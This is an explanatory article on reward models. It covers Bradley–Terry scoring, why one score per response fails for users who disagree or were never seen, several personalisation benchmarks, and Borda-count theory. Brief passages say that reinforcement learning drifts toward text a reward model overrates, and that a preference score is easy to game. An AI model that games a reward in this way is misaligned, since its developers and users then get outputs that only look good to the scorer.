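# Why single-score reward models fail on new users, and Bradley–Terry models with several objectives

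## How a reward model learns one score from many people's choices

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Companies that build language models train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores in place of human judgment to train a chatbot or pick the best of several answers. The usual kind, a scalar reward model, gives each response one number that is the same for every user. This works when people want roughly the same thing, but the score can be a poor guide to what a user prefers when people want different things or when the chatbot's users differ from the people who supplied the choices.

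### From choices to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot using choices made by people called raters. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), hired raters read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

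Comparing answers is often easier for people than giving each one a mark out of ten, and often more reliable, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning.

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, whose last layer turns its internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers replace that layer with a linear layer that has a single output. The network reads the prompt and the response and produces a final internal state, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in a typical model with 8 billion parameters). The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Fine-tuning on the raters' choices adjusts those weights, and often the rest of the network too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes for reward models,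 from 350 million parameters to about 70 billion. A recent large example, in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a single output.

Training needs a link between scores and choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of their matches:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

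Here y₁ and y₂ are two responses to the same prompt, and r₁ and r₂ are their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The training loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ is the score of the response the rater chose and r⁻ the score of the other. Suppose the model puts one response ahead by 1. If the rater chose that response, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the other, it is 1.31. Each training step pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down, with a force equal to the probability the model had put on the wrong answer: 0.27 when the model had the order right, 0.73 when it had it backwards. Readers who know some statistics will recognise logistic regression, applied to differences between scores.

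Reward modelling differs from sport in how often each competitor is compared. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts it with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. The site had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 each, so each chatbot's score can be estimated from its own results. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison. A thousand responses then give 500 comparisons, far too few to estimate a thousand separate scores. The model therefore has to learn a rule that predicts a score from features of the text, and its scores for new responses are only as good as those features.

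Sun and colleagues also state the formula's assumptions about people. In their derivation, every response has one true value. Each rater sees that value plus a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases for two responses is random and follows a logistic distribution. The derivation therefore treats the judgments of two raters who disagree as noisy readings of the same quantity. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that RLHF in general also treats raters as interchangeable and conflict between them as noise around a shared truth.

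### Only gaps within a prompt count

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model scores the two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and the two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. The gap is 1 for each prompt, so the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is the same for both. The hundred-point difference between the prompts is meaningless, but nothing in the training data can correct it. More generally, adding a constant c(x) to the score r(x, y) of every response y to a prompt x leaves the fit unchanged, and the constant can differ for every prompt. If the model gives different users different scores, the constant can also vary by user.

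In *Rufus-Air* (2026), their account of training a language model at Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues used one open reward model to score responses from several public collections of human choices. Rejected responses in one collection averaged 12.08, while chosen responses in another averaged −4.23. The rejected responses were not necessarily better, and the team warns against reading the scores that way.

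For this reason, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the user's chosen response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Pairwise accuracy correctly ignores offsets, but it also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a correct ranking counts the same whether the gap is small or large.

### Putting the score to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which means generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. For example, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to generate 40 candidates per prompt and reward models to choose among them.

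Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process drifts toward odd text that the reward model never met in training and may overrate. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

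Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, which Halpern and colleagues give in slightly different notation, π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A constant added to every score for a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, so it cancels here too, but differences between scores remain. With β at 0.1, scoring 1 higher than a rival multiplies a response's relative odds by about 22,000, so a small error about what people prefer can greatly change what the chatbot writes.

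Engineering choices can still make offsets matter. *Rufus-Air* subtracted points from overlong responses, but only when the raw score was positive. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine where zero lies, so an arbitrary constant helped determine which long responses lost points.

That project is also fairly typical of current practice. The team ran RLHF last of eight training stages because it considered a preference score the easiest reward to game. RLHF raised the model's win rate on a set of creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, with another language model as judge. The team used an existing reward model and collected no new human choices, so the scores reflected the tastes of people with no connection to the project or its eventual users.

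### Users the model has seen and users it has not

A seen user is someone whose choices went into training. Everyone else is an unseen user, including almost everybody who uses a chatbot. Even in the InstructGPT project, where customers wrote many of the prompts, contractors judged the responses, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor might misread what the customer wanted.

Testing a reward model on new pairs from seen users is therefore different from testing it on unseen users. Barreto and colleagues call success with new pairs from seen users intra-user generalisation, and success across the whole population, including unseen users, inter-user generalisation. A scalar reward model doesn't take information about the user as input, so it makes the same predictions for seen and unseen users. It behaves as if there were a single user whose preferences are the average of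 everyone's.

Results on unseen users also depend on how much data the model has about each user at the time of the test. In zero-shot prediction, it has none and can only apply what it learned from other people. In few-shot adaptation, the user first makes a handful of choices, and the developer fits a small user-specific part of the model to them while keeping the rest fixed. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues gave their models 12 choices from each new user and tested the models on other pairs. A company could ask a willing customer for 12 choices, but it has none on a first visit, and a good few-shot result is not evidence of how well the model will predict that customer's choices then.

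### Three failures that look alike

Low accuracy on unseen users can come from at least three different problems, and the literature often runs them together.

Suppose half of all raters prefer short answers and the other half prefer long ones. A single score must rank a given long answer either above or below a short one, and it will be wrong for half the people either way. That half includes raters whose choices are in the training data, so the error comes from disagreement between raters rather than from users being new.

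Suppose every rater likes long answers and every customer likes short ones. A single score could serve every customer well, but the model learned the wrong score from these raters. Using raters who share the customers' preferences would fix this mismatch between the two populations.

Finally, failed adaptation can occur in a model that has a user-specific part. Such a model can represent a user's preference for short answers, but after ten choices from that user its estimate may still be poor, perhaps worse than the average it started from.

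The clearest demonstration of the problem of disagreement uses simulated users. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) created 60 simulated users with conflicting tastes and had them all judge the same pool of responses. Users disagreed about which response was better on 37% of the distinct pairs. A single scoring rule for everyone reached 52% accuracy on held-out pairs, while a rule fitted to each user reached 91%. A single score can therefore do little better than chance even for people whose choices it was trained on. But the researchers designed these users to disagree, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people disagree in ways a model can learn. On Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices, removing the user-specific part of the same method changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage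 point. The researchers caution that the data may still contain weaker individual tastes, or tastes their method cannot represent.

The measured mismatch between a reward model and new people depends heavily on how different they are from the people it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for contractors in the training set. The loss was small, but all the contractors worked on the same project. Eldagla and colleagues found even less of a drop within one dataset, Community Alignment, where their shared scoring rule beat an off-the-shelf reward model by about three points for both seen and unseen users. A rule fitted on another dataset, PRISM, did worse than the off-the-shelf model when they applied it to Community Alignment. The two datasets differ in their prompts and responses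 as well as their people, so the change of raters may not fully explain this result.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) offers a more direct sign that reward models lean toward some populations. It ranked the scores that reward models give to the possible answers to opinion questions, and found that the models consistently favoured the opinions of certain sociodemographic groups. This finding does not measure how many of a new user's choices a model gets wrong.

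Adapting a reward model to a new user has failed in tests with both real and simulated users, but the cause is harder to identify with real users. Eldagla and colleagues gave their model 5, 10, 25 or 50 choices from each of 60 real people it had not seen. It never did better than the shared rule it started from, and with 5 choices it did 1.2 points worse, because the user-specific part was fitting noise. The method may have been too weak, or these people's choices may have contained little individual taste to learn. Simulated users rule out the second explanation, because the experimenter builds in their differences. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), each simulated user was a different weighting of ten existing reward models, and two of the personalised methods still got worse after 50 examples from the new user. The test had only five simulated users, but other methods improved,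 so the failure was specific to some methods rather than inherent to adaptation.

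## What tests on unseen users show

To test a reward model on unseen users, researchers need to know who made each choice, which many datasets don't record. Anthropic's HH dataset, for example, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters but doesn't separate one rater's choices from another's, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Choices can be grouped by rater in that paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, and in PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024).

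Researchers without such records often simulate users. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) builds its users from existing reward models. Another approach starts from ratings of separate qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and combines them differently for each simulated user. People supplied the ratings in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), but GPT-4 supplied those in *UltraFeedback* (2023). Users simulated from *UltraFeedback* ratings therefore reflect no human judgment of the responses.

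| Collection | Whose preferences | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 real people | Replies in their own conversations with 21 language models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 real people in five countries | Four replies to a prompt |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real people, hired and trained as raters | Two summaries of a Reddit post |
| Chatbot Arena | Real visitors to a public website | Replies from two anonymous chatbots |
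| PersonalLLM | Simulated users made from ten reward models | Eight replies to a prompt |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated users made from real people's ratings | Two replies to a prompt |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, or simulated users made from its ratings | Four replies to a prompt |

### Who the users are

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries. Each first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then wrote their own prompts, some on any subject and others on their values or a controversy, and up to four language models replied. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The sample is broader than most, but everyone spoke English, and it leans White, Western and educated. The median participant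 made only 19 comparisons. Because all participants wrote their own prompts, the data contain no direct record of two people disagreeing about the same pair of replies.

In the Community Alignment dataset, at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, and the median rater made 67 comparisons. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

Zhang and colleagues also changed how they generated the replies, because they suspected that ordinary replies are too alike to reveal what people want. They had 21 language models respond to everyday prompts and sorted the replies by the values they expressed. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included at least one that leaned toward traditional values. A rater who would like a religious reply can't show it by choosing among four secular ones. When the researchers told a model to write four replies together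 that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method for most of the opening replies in Community Alignment.

PRISM's replies come from many models, but that did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues relabelled the replies with an automatic judge that always favoured one chosen value, then trained language models on the result. These models expressed that value hardly more often than the original models did. Models trained the same way on the more varied replies beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. A single score can therefore look adequate on a collection because people had little to disagree about in its replies.

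Training raters to apply a common standard can also remove disagreement. The 64,832 comparisons in Reddit TL;DR come from real people, but Stiennon and colleagues trained them to judge how faithfully a summary conveys the post and monitored how often each one agreed with the researchers. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of pairs, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These "users" are workers applying someone else's criteria, so their differences may have little to do with taste. The agreement rates also suggest that even a good model would fall well short of 100% accuracy on these data.

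For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 raters in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, removed raters who often disagreed with the rest, and dropped prompts on which the helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. This filtering removed about half of all the ratings. It makes sense for measuring quality, but it also removes differences in taste, as the team acknowledged. Xu and colleagues then reintroduced disagreement by simulating users. They gave each simulated user a set of weights for the five qualities, and the user prefers whichever response has the higher weighted total.

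Chatbot Arena comes closest to ordinary use. Visitors ask whatever they like and learn the two chatbots' names only after voting, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) drew on votes from thousands of people, but few of them voted often enough to be useful for these tests. After keeping only active users and removing ties, Xu and colleagues had 38 people left, each with at least 25 comparisons available for training.

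*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked the chatbots separately for each of those active users and compared the results with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings. Such a large difference between two ways of scoring votes suggests that much of the users' apparent disagreement about which chatbots are best comes from estimating a ranking from too few votes.

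PersonalLLM avoids the shortage of votes because its users can judge any number of responses. Each user is a weighted sum of ten reward models:

Rᵘ(x, y) = w₁ᵘ · RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀ᵘ · RM₁₀(x, y)

Here RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the reward models' scores for response y to prompt x, and the w's are the user's weights, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. Zollo and colleagues draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter, α. A very small α puts nearly all of a user's weight on one reward model, and a large α makes the users nearly identical.

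The team also tried a common alternative, describing a person to a model and having it judge as that person would. *PRISM-X* (2026) used this approach with GPT-4o and the profiles of PRISM participants. In the PersonalLLM test, a majority of 500 such personas chose the same reply for close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half of prompts for the weighted users. The weighted users were much more varied, but that doesn't make them realistic, and Zollo and colleagues don't claim that they closely resemble people.

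### An existing model against one trained on the users

Xu and colleagues compared two scalar reward models and several personalised methods on four of these collections. The first scalar model was Skywork V2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they used unchanged. For the second, they trained a new Bradley–Terry scorer on Skywork's final internal state for each response, using the pooled choices of the seen users. The comparison therefore shows what happens when developers retrain the scorer on their own users, but the team did not test retraining the whole network.

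The pooled data consisted of 4,500 comparisons from 100 seen users in PersonalLLM (45 each), 2,500 from 50 in HelpSteer2, 2,000 from 20 in TL;DR, and 475 from 19 in Chatbot Arena. Each test had as many unseen users as seen ones. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of pairwise accuracy, in percent, over five runs with different random seeds.

| Test | Skywork V2, seen | Skywork V2, unseen | Bradley–Terry, seen | Bradley–Terry, unseen |
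|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 81.6 ± 1.6 | 82.4 ± 1.4 | 88.8 ± 3.2 | 89.0 ± 3.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 67.0 ± 0.3 | 67.4 ± 0.3 | 63.0 ± 3.7 | 63.2 ± 3.8 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 64.5 ± 0.8 | 64.6 ± 0.8 | 63.2 ± 4.8 | 64.3 ± 3.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 80.3 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.4 | 80.3 ± 2.0 | 78.1 ± 3.0 |

For unseen users, retraining raised accuracy by 6.6 points on PersonalLLM and lowered it by 4.2 on HelpSteer2. Retraining made little difference on the two datasets with real people's choices. When the number of comparisons per seen user on TL;DR rose from 100 to 150, the retrained model reached 65.2% accuracy, still within a point of Skywork.

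The loss on HelpSteer2 is only slightly larger than the spread between runs, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Xu and colleagues also ran a version with a smaller α, in which most simulated users care almost entirely about one of the five qualities. In that version, the retrained model fell to 53.0 ± 4.5% on unseen users, barely above chance, while Skywork scored 62.6 ± 0.2%.

The correlations between ratings may help explain these results. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness correlates strongly with correctness (0.94) but hardly at all with verbosity (0.06). A general reward model will therefore probably serve users who care about correctness or helpfulness fairly well. The retrained scorer had to learn from a small pool of choices in which some users rewarded length and others ignored it. It also had fewer comparisons than the 4,096 numbers in each internal state, so it may have fitted chance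 patterns in the sample, which would help explain why its results varied so much between runs.

PersonalLLM's users conflict less than their design suggests. Even with α at 0.001, where almost every user is a copy of one of the ten reward models, the retrained scorer got 81.8% of unseen users' choices right. A single score can be that accurate only if the ten models rank most pairs the same way. They may still rank different replies first among eight good ones, which is how Zollo and colleagues measured variety. So the gain on PersonalLLM mainly shows that a new scorer can learn the average of ten reward models. The average of a human population could be harder to learn or less useful.

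In three of the four tests, the retrained model did about as well on unseen users as on seen ones, which suggests that its errors came from disagreement between users rather than from users being new. The best personalised method in the comparison reached 71.2% accuracy for unseen users on HelpSteer2, so at least some of the retrained model's errors came from giving everyone the same score.

Chatbot Arena is only an apparent exception, because its unseen groups happened to contain people whose choices were harder to predict. The retrained model scored 2.1 points lower on unseen users, but Skywork, which had not trained on either group in this experiment, scored 3.4 points lower on the same people. The same 38 users took part in every run, and only their assignment to the two groups changed. Together they supplied 571 test comparisons, about 15 each, so a difference of a point or two between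 models depends on a handful of votes.

These tests could hardly have revealed a mismatch between raters and customers, however, because the seen and unseen users came from the same pool. Depending on the test, both groups were simulated with the same recipe, worked as raters on the same project or regularly visited the same website. The number of people was also small, with 20 unseen users in TL;DR and 19 in Chatbot Arena. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the writers in its test of writing style strictly separate from those in training, which left only five writers in its standard test set.

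### When the prompt states the preference

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can change their ranking of the same responses when the user wants a different style. For each of 1,097 initial prompts about chat, writing, reasoning and safety, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response was then given a new prompt, designed to make that response the best of the four. For example, a terse, highly formal response about armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one is paired with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. The dataset also includes two paraphrases of every prompt.

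The researchers tested 24 models and scoring methods. A version of Skywork V2 built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. Picking the best of all four responses was harder. A 235-billion-parameter language model that wrote out a full ranking did best, at 49.27%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The smaller Skywork model nearly matched it, at 49.16%.

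Zhou and Li interpret the drop from 70% to 49% as a sign that reward models can't reliably find the best of several candidates. Some drop is inevitable, because the right response has to score higher than three others at once. If a model got each of those comparisons right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed only 34% of the time. The actual rate of 49% is higher, which means the errors cluster in certain sets of responses.

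The two leading models differed more when prompts were paraphrased. Skywork ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt in 58% of cases, while the large language model did so in 16%. Scalar models also outperformed models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. When one developer released both kinds on the same underlying model, the scalar version scored 62.7% on pairs and the DPO version 55.4%.

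RMGAP measures how well a model's scores reflect requirements stated in the prompt. The test has no users, and the prompt contains all the information about the preference that a model needs. A scalar reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can give a formal response a high score for the lawyer and a low one for the teenagers. Low scores on RMGAP are therefore not evidence that one score per response is too few. Many real users don't state their requirements, and language models wrote all the responses and tailored prompts in RMGAP, so it is unclear how the models would rank with text from people.

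### When the model has to guess the preference

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, withholds the user's preference from the reward model. Its 2,830 questions, one per user, come from an existing collection that lists the points each user wanted an answer to cover. The questions concern art and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one answer that covers the user's points and another that deliberately avoids them. The reward model receives only the question and the answers.

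Scalar models scored between 48.5% and 74.95%, depending on the model and the subject:

| Scalar model | Art | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 1B | 62.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 60.9 | 70.4 | 69.2 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 63.2 | 67.3 | 67.1 |

Larger models were not consistently better. InternLM2 improved a lot from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters and then got worse at 20 billion. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so InternLM2's drop on questions about society is too large to be chance, but many of the differences among the Skywork models could be chance. The best result without the user's list and profile was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. When the researchers gave Gemini the list and profile, it scored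 between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the pairs are easy for a model to judge with that information.

Reward models that know nothing about the user score higher than the 50% one might expect. Ma and colleagues explain this by noting that many personal requirements are things most people would want. In the first example on society, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor. One answer encourages that conversation and the other gives technical detail instead, so a general reward model can use common sense to choose correctly.

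Another likely reason is that the chosen and rejected answers also differ in general quality, although the researchers say they differ only in how well they meet the user's personal requirements. In the researchers' own human ratings, on a five-point scale, the chosen answers averaged between 4.89 and 4.97 for helpfulness, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. This gap is far smaller than the one for personal requirements, where the rejected answers averaged below 1.5, but a reward model trained to detect quality could use it. The answers also differ in writing style. A simple classifier that saw only how often each answer used common words such as "the" and "of" identified the chosen answer with 61% to 65% accuracy. Unlike the reward models, it had trained on similar pairs, so its accuracy doesn't prove that they used the same clues.

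The gap between about 75% and 98% measures how much a model loses by not knowing what this user wants. No scalar model could close it without more information in the prompt. Supplying that information is not easy. When Ma and colleagues added the user's earlier questions to the prompt, the existing reward models generally did worse. No user chose between these answers, so the test measures agreement with a written list, which may leave out things that would affect a real user's choice.

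The team also trained Bradley–Terry models on the choices of Chatbot Arena users and tested them on these questions. This transfer is harder than the one in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, because the people, the questions and the way of deciding the right answer all change. Without the user's profile, a model built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 69.0%, 71.2% and 71.0% on the three subjects, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored only 59.3%, 57.5% and 60.9%. Both were trained on the same people's choices, so changing the underlying model alone shifted accuracy on new users by around ten points.

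## What one score learns from people who disagree

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways, y₁ and y₂, and has two types of user. Type A users value y₁ over y₂ by 1 point, and type B users value y₂ over y₁ by 3 points. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, type A users pick y₁ 73% of the time and type B users pick it 5% of the time.

Now train a scalar reward model on the pooled choices of a group that is 70% type A. The pooled data show how often y₁ won, but not who chose it:

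0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

The loss is lowest when the model predicts this rate, which takes a score gap of about 0.10 in favour of y₁. But y₂ has the higher average utility across users, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. Type B users care three times as much as type A users, yet choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Type B's choices are therefore 45 percentage points from an even split, only about twice as far as type A's 23.

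If the company then releases the chatbot to a population that is 40% type A, the model still ranks y₁ first, although y₁ now wins only 32% of comparisons.

| Share of type A | Win rate of y₁ | Average utility of y₁ minus y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59.4% | +0.2 |
| 70% | 52.6% | −0.2 |
| 40% | 32.1% | −1.4 |

Choices and average utility point in opposite directions whenever type A makes up between 66% and 75% of the group.

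### Why the scores follow average win rates

With more than two responses, the pooled model ranks them by Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved. Borda count is a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. Here it is the share of comparisons that a response wins, averaged over the alternatives:

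B(y) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

P is the pooled probability across all users. The theorem states that r(y) > r(y′) exactly when B(y) > B(y′).

The proof looks at how the loss changes when one response's score goes up slightly. That change is proportional to the sum, over all alternatives y′, of

σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − P(y preferred to y′)

At the minimum, this sum is zero for every response, so each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Against the same opponents, a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so the response that actually wins more often must have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, although the early versions assumed a single set of scores generated all the choices.

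The count is an average over alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives are in the data. We can add a third response, y₃, to the example with 70% type A users. Type A users put it 3 points below y₂, and type B users put it halfway between y₁ and y₂.

| Response | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 52.6% | 74.2% | 63.4% |
| y₂ | 47.4% | – | 91.2% | 69.3% |
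| y₃ | 25.8% | 8.8% | – | 17.3% |

Now y₂ comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about y₁ and y₂. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-copies of an existing response can also alter the scores. Language models produce many near-copies.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If type A raters always chose y₃ over y₂, despite preferring y₂, the average for y₂ would fall to 36% and y₁ would come first again.

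Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Training on those labels ranks each response by how many others the majority prefers it to, which is another voting rule, called Copeland. Here the majority prefers y₁ to both other responses, so y₁ ranks first under Copeland, although it ranks second under Borda.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a score for each response that can be set independently of the others. A real reward model computes every score with the same function of the text, so fitting one pair affects the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear scorer on fixed features can rank two responses incorrectly even when every rater agrees which is better. This happens when misranking that pair improves the fit on other pairs enough to lower the total loss.

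### When the ranking departs from average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a condition under which Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way. The difference between how much a user values a response and the average value must be random, independent across responses, and equally variable for every response. Ordinary noise in people's judgments may meet this condition. Differences between user types don't, because knowing a user's type tells us something about how that user values every response.

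In the researchers' example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The model learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

Borda count can fail to pick the response with the highest average utility even when a majority prefers it. In another of their examples, 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and response c is worth 2 to everyone. Response a has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But a wins only 60% of its comparisons, while b wins 65% because 90% of people prefer it to c. Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable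 over those that some love and others hate.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for such effects in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer, then calculated Borda counts while varying how often each answer appeared in comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer for 136. On a question about buying an electric car, when all answers appeared equally often, the Borda count's top answer was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The researchers used a formula to convert answer shares into group values, so these values don't directly measure how strongly people felt.

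*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on the loss of utility when users' utilities lie between 0 and 1. If users pick the better response 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, the Borda winner has at least 85% of the highest possible average utility, given enough data. If they pick it 95% of the time, the guarantee falls to 36%. Both guarantees are worst cases. In the two-type example, y₁ has 78% of the average utility of y₂ on the 95% scale, with each user's less-liked response worth 0.

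A better training algorithm cannot fix this using the same data. A second population, in which all users are alike and value y₁ over y₂ by 0.10, would also choose y₁ 52.6% of the time, so its pooled choices would look exactly like those of the 70% type A group. Average utility is higher for y₁ in the second population and for y₂ in the first, but any algorithm trained only on pooled choices must give the same answer for both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result for users who always choose what they value more, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to a broad class of models in which choices are partly random.

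Knowing which choices came from the same person helps distinguish the two populations. If users judged the pair twice, independently, their two answers would match about 50% of the time in the second population and 70% of the time in the two-type population, because type B users nearly always repeat their answer. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices from the same person to estimate how much users differ and to correct DPO training accordingly, without any other information about the raters.

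### What it is worth to know the user

Barreto and colleagues consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time. Choosing between the answers at random in those proportions leaves everyone unhappy about half the time, which spreads the dissatisfaction without reducing it.

The researchers then compare choosing a response before and after learning who the user is. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers y₁ to y₂, and let E mean the average over users. Then

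E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

The left side is the success rate when the choice can depend on the user, and the right side is the best success rate with one choice for everyone. For each user, the larger of z and 1 − z is at least as big as either of them, so its average over users is at least as big as the average of z or the average of 1 − z. The two sides are equal when all users lean the same way, because knowing the user then doesn't improve the success rate.

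In the example with 70% type A, the best single choice succeeds 52.6% of the time, while giving y₁ to type A and y₂ to type B succeeds 79.8% of the time. With 40% type A, knowing each user's type raises the success rate from 68% to 86%. The model trained on the first group succeeds only 32% of the time here.

The inequality assumes that z is known exactly for each user. A model has to estimate z from the user's choices or by fitting a mixture of user types, and a poor estimate can eliminate the gain. Barreto and colleagues also derive an error bound that depends on the number of raters.

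### Contested pairs look like agreed ones

In theory, a contested pair should get a small score gap, like the 0.10 in the example. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with reward models from 2024. It used MultiPref, which has four raters for each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, including the ratings that its creators had filtered out for disagreement. Raters preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

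The researchers read a sample of these disagreements to find the causes. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. Vague prompts and formatting were other common causes. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in what people wanted rather than carelessness.

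The team trained several reward models based on Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict the raters' combined HelpSteer2 scores. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, much closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie.

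The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify contested pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two larger published models, Skywork with 27 billion parameters and Nemotron with 70 billion, scored 0.49 and 0.40.

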